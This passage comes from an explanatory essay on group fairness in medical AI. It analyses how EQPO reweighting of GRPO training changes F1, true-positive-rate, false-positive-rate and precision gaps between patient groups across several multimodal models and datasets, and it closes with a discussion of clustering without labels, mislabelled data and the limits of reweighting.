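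They don't argue against parity criteria. They report gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and precision, and describe measures of this kind as necessary but not sufficient for fair treatment of patients. They also report F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

The table compares GRPO with EQPO (with group labels available) on three models. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group averages across diagnoses and datasets.

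| Model and method | F1 gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | Precision gap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO | 0.092 | 10.4 points | 8.5 points | 16.6 points | 0.301 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO | 0.053 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 22.7 | 0.302 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 0.097 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 0.255 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, EQPO | 0.045 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 16.8 | 0.265 |
| MedGemma-4B, GRPO | 0.080 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 22.4 | 0.312 |
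| MedGemma-4B, EQPO | 0.072 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 11.7 | 0.322 |

EQPO narrowed the F1 gap on every model without lowering average F1, but the parity measures gave mixed results. On the first two models, true positive rates became more equal but precision became less equal. On MedGemma-4B, the precision gap halved while the gaps in true and false positive rates grew slightly. Accuracy gaps hardly changed on any model, falling by at most 0.8 points.

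Plain GRPO had an unusually small precision gap on QoQ-Med3-8B. The other four baselines had gaps between 25 and 32 points, wider than EQPO's. But precision gaps also widened as the weights got stronger, from 16.6 points with no weighting to 22.7 with square-root weights and 29.6 with full inverse-size weights. Full weights gave the smallest gap in true positive rates, 4.7 points, but average F1 fell to 0.272.

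A model can also have a narrow gap between groups because it predicts the same thing for everybody. After GRPO training, Qwen's figures for the largest skin dataset, ISIC-2020, match those of a model that calls every lesion benign. Its accuracy was 89% in the oldest age band and at least 97% in the others, and the gaps in true and false positive rates were zero, but it missed every malignant lesion in every group.

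The same failure can make precision look more equal. The published figures imply that a diagnosis the model never gives is counted as having no false positives. A model that starts to diagnose cancer will produce some false positives, so its precision gap can widen as it becomes more useful. This may explain part of the increase on Qwen.

### Which patients gained

Results for each group show more directly whether any group is neglected. Dai and colleagues report them for MedGemma-4B on six of the seven datasets, covering 33 combinations of group and dataset. F1 rose in 25 of these, fell in seven and stayed the same in one.

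The lowest F1 of any group rose on all six datasets, which is what critics of parity want from training. On chest X-rays it rose from 0.253 to 0.340, but on HAM10000, a skin dataset, it rose only from 0.185 to 0.186. On HAM10000, F1 rose from 0.222 to 0.309 for patients aged 51 to 75 but fell from 0.262 to 0.186 for those aged 26 to 50, who became the group with the lowest F1.

On ISIC-2020, EQPO raised F1 from 0.469 to 0.595 for patients over 75. For the two age bands under 51, F1 stayed just below 0.50, about what a model would score by calling every lesion benign. This would be expected if the model's answers to prompts about these patients' malignant lesions were all wrong, so that the prompts gave no training signal.

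Some of these changes could be due to chance. The chest X-ray test set has 225 images, spread over 14 findings and four age bands. The ultrasound test set has 96 recordings, equivalent to 16 patients with six recordings each. Averaging the main results over four training runs doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few test patients. The ISIC-2020 and mammography results are more reliable because their test sets are larger, with 6,625 and 4,000 images.

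The extra calculation takes less than 0.1% of training time. Like group DRO, though, the version in the table works only if each patient's group is known.

### Finding difficult cases without group labels

When labels are missing, EQPO uses a standard clustering method to group cases with similar rewards. For example, five answers about a chest X-ray might receive graded rewards of 0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. These five numbers represent the case, which is grouped with others that have similar numbers. Small clusters with low rewards then get more weight.

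Dai and colleagues hid patients' ages during training on two datasets, then compared the clusters with those ages. In each dataset, one cluster contained mainly older patients from a minority. On HAM10000, that cluster's average weight was 2.1, compared with 0.001 for the majority's cluster. Size alone can't explain that ratio, because the square root of a size ratio can't exceed 90 in a dataset with 8,012 training images. Most of the difference must come from lower rewards. Individual cases in the majority's cluster had almost no influence.

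On QoQ-Med3-8B, clustering by rewards gave an F1 gap of 0.072, compared with 0.081 for random clusters and 0.092 for no clusters. The reported gaps in precision and false positive rate were slightly smaller with no clusters, although Dai and colleagues write that clustering by rewards did better than both alternatives on every fairness measure.

On MedGemma-4B, training without labels produced the highest average F1 of any method, 0.351, but wider gaps than plain GRPO. The F1 gap was 0.107, compared with 0.080 for GRPO, and the gap in true positive rates was 11.6 points, compared with 6.5. The paper's abstract lists a 27.2% smaller precision gap on this model alongside a 12.5% rise in F1 without labels, but the two figures come from different training runs, and training without labels gave a wider precision gap than GRPO.

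The clusters may also reflect differences other than demographic ones, and Dai and colleagues mention scanner type and hospital as possibilities. A hospital with poor equipment may well deserve more attention, but giving it more won't necessarily help older patients.

Adversarially reweighted learning instead trains a second model to find regions where errors are predictable. Dai and colleagues consider it unsuitable for their models because it needs this second model and assumes a fixed set of possible outputs.

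Any method that gives difficult cases more weight has the same problem as the filters that remove high-loss samples. In the cut-off example, a positive label at a score of 4 could belong to a member of B, who should get more weight, or to a member of A whose record is wrong. If the data contain only the score and the label, no formula can distinguish the two cases.

More information can distinguish hard cases from mislabelled ones. In this example, group labels would be enough, as would another feature that differs between the groups. Better labels also help. Biopsies confirmed every cancer in the skin dataset PAD-UFES-20, so a cancer that the model keeps missing there is probably hard to classify rather than mislabelled.

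A developer can also test whether giving a sample extra weight improves predictions on trusted validation data. It should help with similar cases if the sample is hard but correctly labelled, and make predictions worse if the label is wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a method by Li and Liu that uses validation data to tune individual weights, but it needs group labels because it targets equal opportunity.

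Weighting whole groups is less sensitive to individual labelling mistakes, because one wrong label barely changes a large group's mean reward. Clustering by rewards loses some of this protection, because a mislabelled case tends to earn low rewards and join a difficult cluster. If one of the model's ten answers happens to match the wrong label, GRPO gives that answer a high score and the cluster's weight multiplies it.

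### When more weight is not enough

Weights lose their effect once a network fits all its training data, as happened with group DRO on CelebA. Under cross-entropy, if the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, a sample with a weight of 10 has a gradient of only 0.01 in size on that label's logit. This is half the gradient of an unweighted sample whose correct label has a probability of 98%. EQPO has a similar limit for cases the model always gets right.

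Weights also add no information. If the training data includes only 50 people from B, and they are too few to show how B's features relate to its labels, giving each person a weight of 19 makes the model fit their peculiarities more closely. Solving that problem requires more data from B or information from similar groups.

Changing the weights can be enough when a group's existing samples are sufficient to find the right answer but are outnumbered. In the cut-off example, 50 people from B among 1,000 are enough to estimate roughly where B's cut-off belongs. Training on average loss would produce that cut-off only if a developer found about 190 more people from B, whereas changing the weights requires no new data.

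Ceccon and colleagues found that even removing a group altogether seldom changed the gap much, so developers have reason to check whether a group's share of the training data matters before they pay for more. They can do this without new data by raising the group's weight. If predictions for the group improve on test data, its small share was making them worse. If they improve only on the training data, the group probably has too few samples. If they improve on neither, the model may already have fitted the data, or the data may have missing features or bad labels, and more samples of the same kind may not help.
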